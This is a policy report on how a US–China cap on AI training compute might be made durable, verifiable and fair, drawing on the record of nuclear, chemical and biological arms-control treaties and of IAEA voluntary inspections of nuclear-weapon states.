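The United States could make a compute cap hard to reverse. A president can quickly revoke an executive order, but only Congress can repeal a statute. A treaty alone might be less secure than it looks, since George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. The safest arrangement would probably be a treaty and a statute that set the same FLOP limit, with the statute remaining in force until Congress voted to change it. No such federal limit exists. The Illinois law should survive a change of governor, but it requires audits and does not cap compute.

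In China, no election will replace the government that signs, but no independent court or legislature could hold the Party to its own law. Friedman lists "externally credible limits on Party discretion" among the things the Chinese system is poorly suited to provide. American diplomats also point out that Beijing ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. A cap would have to survive many unrelated disputes of that sort.

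#### A loss on defection

A purely self-interested government will keep a limit if it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Suppose a government gains nothing from a violation that inspectors catch. If inspectors would catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed the gain from an undetected one. If they would catch only one in ten, the penalty must be more than nine times that gain. At present neither government would lose anything by training larger models, because neither has promised not to.

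Plan A would create the loss by making each country's data centres vulnerable to the other. Either side could destroy its rival's compute, if it was willing to lose its own in return. To keep both sides exposed, Chinese companies might build in Canada and American companies in Mongolia. Friedman objects that this could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy everything after a false alarm.

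*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises two further problems. The signal for destroying data centres would be a judgement by experts that somebody's AI had become dangerous, and experts on AI rarely agree. A missile launch, by contrast, can be detected by radar. The destruction might also hurt one country more than the other. If the American economy came to depend more heavily on AI chips than the Chinese one, Beijing could gain an advantage by triggering the destruction. Washington would foresee that and might refuse to sign.

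### Starting at home

A government could pass the first two tests without waiting for its rival. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the team behind Plan A, suggests that Washington start by regulating its own companies, and says it could do so almost immediately. Washington could order a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their chips to serve customers. After that, a company might have to devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Another option is to let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.

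None of these is a compute cap, because a rich enough company could still train an enormous model with its 5 per cent. But they would burden the leading companies heavily, Beijing could see this, and Congress could write them into a statute. They would also meet CCTV's demand that American rules bind American firms.

The paper also answers Bessent. Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, and might also steal algorithms or whole models. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat, whether or not it had agreed to. The size of this effect is uncertain, and an American president who overestimated it would give away part of the lead for nothing.

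Even this proposal depends on the United States staying ahead of China. In one illustration, the authors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent if development goes at full speed, and at around 40 per cent if American companies take as much care as they can while keeping their lead. The authors would consider relaxing the limit if China accelerated. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would restrain itself only as long as it stayed ahead.

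Friedman would also start small, but with both governments. He suggests notifications, limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, and concessions that either side can reverse, such as some relief from export controls. From the start, he would want withdrawal periods, outside help in settling disputes, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Two rivals are much more likely to accept these steps than a halt, and they would find each other's promises easier to believe as earlier ones were kept.

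It could mean a long wait for the states that make no chips. Malaysian companies would still need American licences while Washington and Beijing tried out the arrangement with each other, and the relief from export controls that Friedman has in mind would go to China.

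## What nuclear and chemical disarmament promises show

If Washington and Beijing begin by testing limits on each other, as Friedman suggests, every other government has to wait and trust that something fairer will follow. Non-nuclear states have been waiting on a similar promise since 1968. The pledge to negotiate disarmament, in Article VI of the NPT, was one of the main things the nuclear powers offered in return for other states giving up the bomb. A government that doubts a compute treaty will probably ask what became of that pledge.

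### One sentence without a date

The article is a single sentence in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. It also commits the parties to negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional forces too.

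The words "at an early date" apply to ending the arms race, so the article sets no date for disarmament. It also sets no number of warheads to remove and no penalty for removing none. It mentions international control only in connection with the treaty on general disarmament, which nobody has written. Read literally, the article would let a nuclear power keep every weapon while negotiating in good faith for fifty years.

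The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set deadlines for inspections of non-nuclear states but none for the disarmament negotiations promised in Article VI. Under Article III, non-nuclear states had to start negotiating inspection agreements with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within another 18 months. A founding member had about two years to open its nuclear industry to inspectors. In 1967 Mexico had proposed that Article VI name particular measures, including a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union would accept only general wording.

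### What the judges made of it

The International Court of Justice read the article more strictly in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The judges split over whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons, but they agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament talks and conclude them. They called this "an obligation to achieve a precise result". On that reading, fifty years of fruitless talks would be hard to defend. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and the court set no deadline.

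The Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in April 2014, seeking a binding judgment. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a law firm's note, explains that six of them (China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) had not accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction and did not consent to these cases. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead.

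In October 2016 the court dismissed those three cases as well, without considering whether anyone had broken the duty to negotiate. It can hear a case only if the two sides already have a dispute, and the majority in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) found none between the Marshall Islands and Britain. Ten weeks before suing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But Britain had not attended, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong. The majority concluded that the evidence did not show Britain knew, or must have known, about the accusation.

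The judges split eight to eight in the Marshall Islands' case against Britain, and the president's casting vote dismissed it. Six of the judges came from nuclear-armed states, and all six voted to dismiss. Judges don't represent their governments, but the pattern probably did not reassure the Marshall Islands. In 2017 Britain narrowed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction so that no state could sue it over nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear powers in the NPT had also consented to the court's jurisdiction.

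Lawyers continue to find new duties in the article. Hood (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* that it now forbids nuclear powers from stationing their weapons in allied countries, though it did not in 1968. No court can currently impose this reading on the United States or Russia, however persuasive it is. A compute treaty could avoid this problem by requiring every party to accept a named court or arbitrator when it signs.

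### Warheads since 1968

The arms race continued for almost two decades after the promise to end it early. The world had somewhat under 40,000 warheads in 1968. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives a total of 12,187 for January 2026, 83 per cent below the peak.

Most of that reduction came in the 1990s. The current total includes about 2,400 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, nearly all of them Russian or American. Excluding those, the nine nuclear-armed states have about 9,745 warheads available for use, some 130 more than a year earlier. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that this number has risen for nine consecutive years. Russia has about 4,400 of the usable warheads, the United States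 3,700, China 620, France 290 and Britain 225.

Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it instead raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing the number it holds ready for use. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026, and that France will no longer disclose the arsenal's size.

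New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired in February 2026, and the two governments have not agreed on a replacement. Outsiders also lost the official figures the treaty produced, so estimates of both arsenals now rely more on inference.

### The promises of 2000 and 2010

NPT members review the treaty about every five years, and at two of these conferences they tried to make Article VI more specific. In 2000 they agreed on thirteen practical steps, which the Acronym Institute's *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* (2000) reproduces. The best known is an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals completely, and several others were specific enough to check.

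| Step agreed in 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bring the test ban treaty into force early | Not in force. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs, if possible within five years | Negotiations have not begun |
| Bring the START II treaty into force | It never took effect |
| Preserve and strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
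| Make further unilateral cuts | The American stockpile roughly halved between 2000 and 2009 |

Ten years later the members tried a longer list. The *2010 NPT Review Conference 64-point Action Plan* (2010, copy on the website of Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT) has 22 actions on disarmament, nine of which contain the word "encouraged". In Action 16, the nuclear powers "are encouraged to commit to declare" the bomb material they no longer need, so the action doesn't require them to declare any, or even to commit to doing so.

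In *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report*, Acheson (2015) found definite progress after five years on 5 of the 22 disarmament actions, compared with 12 of the 23 actions on preventing the spread of weapons and 11 of the 18 on nuclear energy. Acheson works for a disarmament campaign, but *Implementation of the 2010 NPT Action Plan*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an academic research centre, also describes progress on disarmament as very limited.

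One action governments did carry out was bringing New START into force, in February 2011. That action named the two states responsible, and they had already signed the treaty. Deadlines also seem to help, though not reliably. In 1995 the members set a 1996 deadline for negotiating the test ban, and diplomats met it, but the five-year target for a ban on producing bomb material achieved nothing.

Deadlines also make it possible to tell which states are late, and by how much. According to the 2010 plan, 18 members still had no full inspection agreement in force, decades after Article III required one. Article VI has no deadline, so nobody can say how late the nuclear powers are. In Pugwash's *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), Cesar Jaramillo complains that without clear measures, "good faith cannot be distinguished from repetition".

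### The 2026 review conference

The members met again in New York in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the immediate obstacle was a line stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (Chatham House, 2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement to improve the review procedure.

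Article VI, then, was not the main cause of the breakdown. But the nuclear powers had already removed much of the substance from the disarmament section. Although they were quarrelling over Ukraine, Iran and one another's arsenals, all five worked together, according to Flatoff and Kimball, to remove language that would have committed them to more specific action.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators deleted or weakened references to the urgency of disarmament, to a successor to New START and to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. They also dropped the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. The cooperation among the five nuclear powers is a warning about a compute treaty in which the United States and China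 hold the only votes, because two rivals who trust each other very little can still cooperate to protect a privilege they share.

The American and Chinese delegations also disagreed about who should move next. The United States proposed talks among all five nuclear powers. China's disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, said China had no interest and called the proposal an attempt to shift the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal onto others. Kristensen and Korda count Russia's arsenal as the largest. The United States has about six usable warheads for every Chinese one, close to its seven-to-one lead in compute. China has been more willing to talk about AI, but it could easily argue there too that the leader should cut first.

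### The nuclear powers' defence

The nuclear powers reply that they have already disarmed a great deal. The world has some 58,000 fewer warheads than in 1986, and the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made nearly all of the cuts. Some cuts went further than any treaty required. George W. Bush, who disliked arms-control agreements, roughly halved the American stockpile.

They also read Article VI as dependent on security conditions. The treaty's preamble calls for easing international tension "in order to facilitate" an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of stocks, which suggests that tension has to ease first. The 2000 steps likewise refer to "undiminished security for all". From 2018 the first Trump administration ran a diplomatic initiative to create the right environment for disarmament. In May 2026 China's delegate said that arms control was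 "not operating in a vacuum".

The record fits this reading fairly well. Arsenals grew while the superpowers feared each other, shrank when the fear passed, and have begun to grow again. But if the nuclear powers disarm only when they feel safe, Article VI seems to add little, since they would presumably do that without it. They also create many of the conditions they cite, because each side's new missiles give the other a reason to keep its own.

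Security conditions also do not easily explain why the US and Russian arsenals are so large. Kristensen and colleagues point out that no other nuclear-armed state sees a need for more than a few hundred warheads. If the United States and Russia each retired five of every six usable warheads, each would still have roughly as many as China.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers after the 2026 conference that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain even if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs. So far, though, nearly all the other states have kept it. The nuclear powers have lost those states' cooperation more than their membership in the treaty, which may be why the nuclear powers have not changed their policies.

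### An equal ban that the powerful ignored

In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons for every party. It includes much of what Article VI leaves out. A state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons must immediately remove them from operational status. The parties have set a ten-year limit for destroying them, which can be extended by up to five years.

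The ban came into force in January 2021 but has not removed any warheads. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any member of NATO. Jaramillo thinks the nuclear powers avoid the ban because engaging with it would expose the gap between what they say about disarmament and what they do. The nuclear powers would answer that the ban ignores the threats that led them to arm.

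Brazil, Indonesia and a hundred other governments could adopt an equal compute cap in the same way, without the suppliers. Its terms might be fair, but without the United States and China it would cover at most 18 per cent of the world's compute and hardly any frontier training.

### Nerve gas and anthrax

The United States and Russia did join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and sets a disarmament schedule, which Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks. Each party had to declare its stocks within 30 days. States that held chemical weapons had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest within ten. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were running.

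Eight states declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia and the United States owned nearly 94 per cent. Both missed the 2007 deadline for destroying their stocks and then the last permitted extension, which ended in April 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. American law gave local communities a say in how the army destroyed the weapons, and people in Kentucky and Colorado did not want incinerators. Russia was short of money and relied partly on foreign aid.

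The United States therefore destroyed its final shell sixteen years late. But everyone knew how late it was and how much remained to be destroyed, and the other parties made the latecomers publish plans and report on progress. Inspectors eventually confirmed the destruction of the entire declared stockpile.

Inspectors could not verify the destruction of chemical weapons that nobody declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and kept some capacity hidden. Investigators later held its air force responsible for several chlorine and sarin attacks. Russia declared no Novichok nerve agents, yet Britain found one in Salisbury in 2018 and accused Russian military intelligence of using it. A count of declared data centres would likewise miss undeclared ones.

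The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also imposes the same ban on every party, and it gave them nine months to destroy their stocks. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, and those five are also the NPT's five nuclear powers.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and because no outsider had the right to inspect the site, that explanation stood until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Negotiators spent much of the following decade on a system of inspections. In 2001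 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger the trade secrets of American biotechnology companies.

### Equality, inspection or usefulness

Equal terms alone do not explain the success of the chemical convention, because the biological convention and the nuclear ban also have equal terms and their results were very different. Another useful comparison is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles.

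| Agreement | Equal terms | Deadline for destruction | Inspectors | Usefulness to the strongest states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VI | No | None | None | High | Large cuts after the Cold War, now ending |
| Nuclear ban | Yes | 10 years | Yes | High | No nuclear-armed state joined |
| Biological convention | Yes | 9 months | None | Disputed | Massive Soviet violation |
| Chemical convention | Yes | 10 years | Yes | Low | All declared stocks destroyed, late |
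| INF Treaty | Yes, for two states | 3 years | Yes, until 2001 | Fairly high | 2,692 missiles destroyed, collapse in 2019 |

The low military value of chemical weapons explains much of the willingness to give them up. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and a nuclear power has a more frightening way to retaliate. Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the United States signed the convention, and President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969. The United States signed the treaties banning these weapons partly because it had already decided it could do without them. The Syrian government cheated because gas was useful against rebels and civilians who had no masks.

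But states have also kept promises to give up weapons they found useful. American and Soviet commanders valued their intermediate-range missiles, yet both countries destroyed them on time. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 and the United States 846, so the side with more missiles gave up more to reach the same limit of zero. An equal compute cap would similarly require a larger sacrifice from the United States. Inspectors visited each side's bases until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, starting several years after the inspections ended. Russia denied this, and the timing may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if inspections deter cheating.

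Inspection would not necessarily have saved the biological convention, because a vat that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax. UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had far more intrusive powers than any ordinary treaty grants, and they still needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. One of their best clues was import records showing that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of the nutrients that bacteria grow in, far more than its hospitals could use. Chips are easier to trace than those nutrients, and much easier than bacteria, so the Iraqi case is an encouraging precedent for compute caps.

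These few cases cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. The chemical convention, for example, began after the Cold War, while the Soviet Union broke the biological convention during it. But the cases suggest that whether a strong state joins depends mostly on how much it wants the weapon, and that inspection matters more once it has joined. Equal terms are not enough to make such a state join or comply. They may do more to win over states that have nothing to destroy and would otherwise object to a privileged class.

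Large training runs are far more useful to the United States and China than nerve gas was, so the treaties between Washington and Moscow are better guides to a compute cap than the chemical convention. Their record is fairly encouraging about how long a deal might last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, the INF Treaty thirty-one and New START fifteen. But that list leaves out agreements such as START II that never took effect. All three treaties have also now ended, and MIRI's researchers think a halt to superintelligence might have to last for decades.

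### Which AI promises resemble Article VI

A cap that binds everyone from the first day avoids the main weakness of Article VI. If American companies had to stop training above 10²⁴ FLOP on the same day as Brazilian ones, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP after that day would be a specific, measurable breach, and nobody would need to judge whether the United States had negotiated in good faith. Other governments would also know from the start whether the suppliers were complying.

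Existing proposals for equal caps still leave much for later. Plan A offers other countries a share of the wealth from AI. MIRI's draft leaves open who will join the United States and China on its council and when states will lift the limits. Promises like these could disappoint as Article VI has, even if every supplier obeyed the cap.

The NPT also contains promises to share benefits. In Article V, the parties promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which were meant for work such as digging canals or harbours, at the lowest possible charge. The explosions proved dirty and impractical, and no non-nuclear state ever received one. Article IV, on nuclear energy, has delivered much more, but it leaves exporters wide discretion over whom they help.

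To do better, a compute treaty would have to state an amount. The United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. If it promised countries with few chips the use of 5 per cent of that, or about 600,000, it would add a fifth to the roughly 3 million now located outside the United States and China. A panel could easily check whether the capacity had arrived.

The timetable would have to be much faster than the one for chemical weapons. On the chemical weapons schedule, the recipients would have 6,000 H100-equivalents after three years, and more than half of the total would arrive in the last three years of a ten-year period. By then, today's chips would probably be too old for frontier training. A percentage of current capacity would also be safer than a fixed number of chips, which would lose value if production kept growing.

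A promise to lift the limits "when it is safe" has the same flaw as a promise to disarm when security conditions permit, since somebody has to decide when that is. Under MIRI's draft, either Washington or Beijing could refuse to lift the limits indefinitely. Both would be bound by the limits, which gives them a reason to lift them that the nuclear powers never had for disarming. But they would have the best existing models and most of the chips in the meantime, so they could wait longer than Brazil could. The treaty could at least list the safety tests in advance and require a published decision, with reasons, every two years.

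Decision-making power is probably the hardest thing to hand over later. Members of the NPT cannot add a deadline to Article VI unless all five nuclear powers agree, and they have never amended the treaty. If a compute treaty begins with a council of two that can admit others when it likes, other governments should expect it to stay a council of two. Negotiators could instead set a date in the treaty, perhaps three years after it starts, when five more seats open automatically and the other parties elect who fills them. Washington and Beijing may well refuse, but other governments would have more leverage before they sign and put their chips under monitoring than afterwards.

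## What voluntary inspections of nuclear-weapon states achieved

Non-nuclear states had a second complaint about the NPT, which was more about business than disarmament. The treaty would require them to open all their peaceful nuclear industry to IAEA inspectors, but the nuclear powers would not have to open any of theirs. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, describes how Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected in 1967. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while their American competitors faced neither risk.

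Diplomats tried and failed to write inspections of the nuclear powers into the treaty. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to getting the big industrial countries to join. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson declared that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA inspect every American nuclear activity except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and France, the Soviet Union and China eventually followed. Each of the five signed a voluntary-offer agreement, under which the state chooses which civilian facilities to open to safeguards.

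China's state broadcaster made a similar demand about AI in 2026, saying Washington must first prove that the rules work against its own companies. A voluntary offer to open some American data centres would be an obvious reply, and would bind Washington much less than a treaty obligation to open them all.

### The American agreement, step by step

The United States and the IAEA signed their agreement in 1977, and the IAEA published it as document INFCIRC/288. It works like this:

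1. The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance. Washington alone decides what goes on the list. In *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, explains that it nominates each new plant, other agencies assess it, and Congress reviews the list.
2. The IAEA selects facilities from the list. It has to take into account that Washington may not favour one American company over a similar one.
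3. The United States supplies design information within 45 days, along with an inventory of the nuclear material on site. The two sides then negotiate the details of the inspections.
4. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and take samples. They normally announce each visit in advance, and an NRC employee accompanies them to licensed plants.
5. The United States may move nuclear material to an unlisted site if it notifies the IAEA first. It may also take a whole facility off the list at any time, in exceptional circumstances without advance notice.

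The IAEA can also choose a lighter regime, under which the operator files design information and accounts but has no routine inspections.

Inspectors follow the same procedures at an American plant as at a similar plant in Japan, but for a different purpose. In Japan they check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In the United States their stated objective is to detect withdrawals of material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". If the US government told the IAEA that it was sending plutonium from a listed store to an unlisted bomb factory, the inspectors would record a permitted withdrawal.

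### Five offers and ten facilities

On paper, the British agreement is about as broad as the American one, and the other three are narrower (Hibbs 2013, *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*). All five states have also signed an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement requiring a state to report more about its nuclear activities. In states without nuclear weapons, it also lets inspectors visit places outside the routine inspections ("complementary access"), partly to look for undeclared work.

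The protocol dates below come from IAEA (2019), and the information on facilities under safeguards in 2024 comes from the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*. Britain needed new agreements when it left the European Union's nuclear inspection system.

| State | Agreement in force | Scope of the offer | Additional Protocol in force | Complementary access | Facilities under safeguards, 2024 |
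|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1978, replaced 2020 | All civilian facilities | 2004, replaced 2020 | Limited | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores |
| United States | 1980 | All civilian facilities | 2009 | Yes, with a security exclusion | 1 store |
| France | 1981 | Narrower | 2004 | Limited | 1 enrichment, 1 reprocessing and 1 fuel plant |
| Russia | 1985 | Narrower | 2007 | None | 1 store |
| China | 1989 | Narrower | 2002 | None | 1 reactor, 1 enrichment plant |

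The IAEA inspected ten facilities in the five nuclear powers, less than 1 per cent of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations it checked worldwide that year. India, a non-member, had 16 facilities under safeguards, more than all five combined.

The United States has the widest gap between the facilities it offers for inspection and those inspectors visit. Its list had close to 300 facilities in 2020, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, and inspectors were visiting one, a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina. Four others submitted accounts but were not inspected. The IAEA had inspected about 20 American facilities since 1980, and had not selected an NRC-licensed plant for inspection since 2010. In 2024, inspectors went to three of France's 17 eligible facilities, on ten visits that took 61 person-days in all. Britain's nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections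 in its report for that year.

### Why the IAEA leaves most of the list alone

The IAEA mostly doesn't ask to visit the other listed plants, because it can't afford to and would learn little. The nuclear powers have not been turning inspectors away from them.

In 1970, a committee of nearly fifty governments designing the new inspections found that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states combined. The IAEA would have had to double its safeguards budget to inspect all the American and British ones. Australia proposed a cheaper way to meet the complaint about unequal competition. The IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and inspect the rest less. Japan, Italy and West Germany agreed, although they had the most to lose from unequal competition.

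Later estimates were no more encouraging. After President Clinton proposed a ban on producing material for bombs in 1993, the IAEA calculated that inspecting all civilian nuclear activity in the five states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that about 875 locations in the five states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would need 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, when the IAEA was doing 8,200. The agency has grown since then, but its figures for 2018 imply about 13,700 days in the field, which would still be far too few.

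The money would also have bought very little security. Finding that no plutonium has been diverted from an American reactor establishes almost nothing, since the United States may make plutonium for bombs elsewhere. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA until 2009, the agency's policy was to add inspections in nuclear-weapon states only if the inspections brought a specific benefit or some government paid for them.

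Governments or commercial customers paid for or required several of the inspections that took place. The United States paid the IAEA to verify that it was diluting weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel. Inspectors went into a Chinese enrichment plant because Russia, which supplied the plant, had required inspections in the contract. Foreign customers of the French and British reprocessing plants also required inspections of some of the plutonium there.

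### The national-security exclusion

The US Additional Protocol uses nearly the same text as the protocols that non-nuclear states sign, which makes it look like the most generous of the five. Hiroshima for Global Peace notes that the United States was the first nuclear-weapon state to host a complementary access visit. But the US protocol has an added clause saying that it does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to activities with direct national security significance, or to locations and information associated with them, and the United States itself decides where that is.

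A non-nuclear state can also protect secrets during a visit. The protocol's provision for "managed access" lets it cover a control panel or keep inspectors out of one room, but it must still let them see and do enough to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. The United States may use managed access too, and it can refuse the visit altogether where national security is at stake.

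The words "associated with" make the exclusion wide enough that it could cover an office, a supplier's workshop or a set of accounts, as well as a warhead plant. For nuclear weapons, this follows from the NPT, which lets the United States have them. But it means the protocol can't be used to find secret weapons work in the United States, which is what it was designed to do in other countries.

### What the offers achieved

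Johnson's offer helped bring important countries into the NPT. West Germany and Japan both publicly stressed the offer's importance. They ratified the treaty in 1975 and 1976, before the United States had signed its inspection agreement. IAEA inspectors did not start work under that agreement until 1981, more than thirteen years after Johnson's speech.

For a while the inspections spread some of the commercial burden. The IAEA began with two power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel, and until 1988 it rotated to different ones about every two years. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American plant making fuel for power reactors, either for full inspections or for reporting. American fuel companies then filed the same reports as their Japanese competitors and took turns receiving the same inspections. The burden on the Americans was much lighter, because they could expect the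 inspectors to leave after two years. Today the American fuel plants only file reports.

The IAEA got some useful practice from the offers. From 1983 to 1985, its inspectors made unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, until the government cancelled the project. Centrifuge plants are among the most sensitive sites the agency inspects, because they can make fuel or bomb material. The NRC says the IAEA still prefers to select American plants where the experience will improve its work in other countries.

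The inspections that came closest to disarmament began in 1993, when Clinton offered to put nuclear material the military no longer needed under safeguards. The IAEA was soon checking highly enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington state. The inspections gave other governments some evidence that this material was staying out of new warheads. But they did not show how much the military had kept, and Clinton chose what to declare surplus.

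The voluntary offers never became a check on weapons, and the IAEA does not claim they did. In 2024 it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 non-nuclear states. For the five nuclear powers, it concluded only that material in selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as the agreements allow, which could be true even if all five were doubling their arsenals.

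The offers have lost much of their value as a symbol of equality. The 2010 review conference called for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, though only in "the most economic and practical way possible". In 2025 the non-aligned countries were still asking the nuclear powers to accept the same comprehensive safeguards as everyone else. Hibbs doubts that more inspections would win much goodwill, because most non-nuclear states care far more about the disarmament promised in Article VI than about who gets inspected. If he is right, supplier states that refused a compute cap would not make up for it by opening their data centres to inspection.

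### If Washington chose the data centres

Suppose a treaty set an equal cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the United States agreed to inspections on the terms of its nuclear agreement. The United States would list some data centres, an international agency would pick a few to visit, and the United States could remove any data centre from the list.

Inspectors could count the chips in a building, identify their models and compare the total with the owner's purchase records. They could also check whether the training records roughly matched the electricity bills. On repeat visits, they would notice if a large number of chips had gone. With good records, they might reasonably conclude that one data centre had kept to the limit for as long as it was on the list.

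Inspectors could not conclude that the United States had kept to the cap. If it listed 99 per cent of its 12 million or so H100-equivalents, 120,000 would be unlisted. If those could all work together at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a training run on them could exceed the cap in under six hours. In four months, the run could reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as large as the biggest of 2025. With 10 per cent unlisted, a run of that size would take twelve days.

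The right to withdraw material would be an even bigger loophole for AI than for plutonium. A half-trained model is a set of files, and one the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on a few hard drives. A company could train a model to just under the limit in a listed data centre, where inspectors would see only a legal run, and then send the files to an unlisted data centre to finish training.

An incomplete list would still have some value, because foreign governments would probably know about an unlisted data centre with 120,000 H100s and could ask why it was missing. But they couldn't insist on an answer, and Washington could always say the site was used for national security work.

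A voluntary offer would be better at easing commercial worries about inspection, which is what Johnson designed his to do. A Brazilian or French AI company that had to show its training code to foreign inspectors would worry about losing its secrets to American rivals. Under Australia's old formula, inspectors would concentrate on the most advanced and commercially sensitive sites, which for AI means the main training centres of a handful of companies. Regular visits there would partly even out the burden. Negotiators would have to be clear that the visits would achieve only this, because a dozen well-chosen visits might satisfy a competitor and still miss the training run that broke the cap.

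### From an offer to a check

The IAEA had little reason to inspect the nuclear powers because they had no limit to break. An equal compute cap would set a limit for the supplier states. Hibbs similarly thinks that the value of inspecting the nuclear powers would be "indisputable" under the proposed ban on producing bomb material. But nearly every important term of the nuclear agreement would have to change.

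| Term of the US nuclear agreement | What a compute cap would need |
|---|---|
| Washington decides which facilities to list | Every site above a set number of chips is on the list |
| Washington can remove a facility at any time | Chips stay on the books until inspectors see them scrapped or installed at another listed site |
| Inspectors visit selected sites, usually with notice | Inspectors choose the day, and can visit unlisted buildings they suspect |
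| Inspectors look for improper withdrawals | Inspectors look for runs above the limit, wherever a company did the parts |
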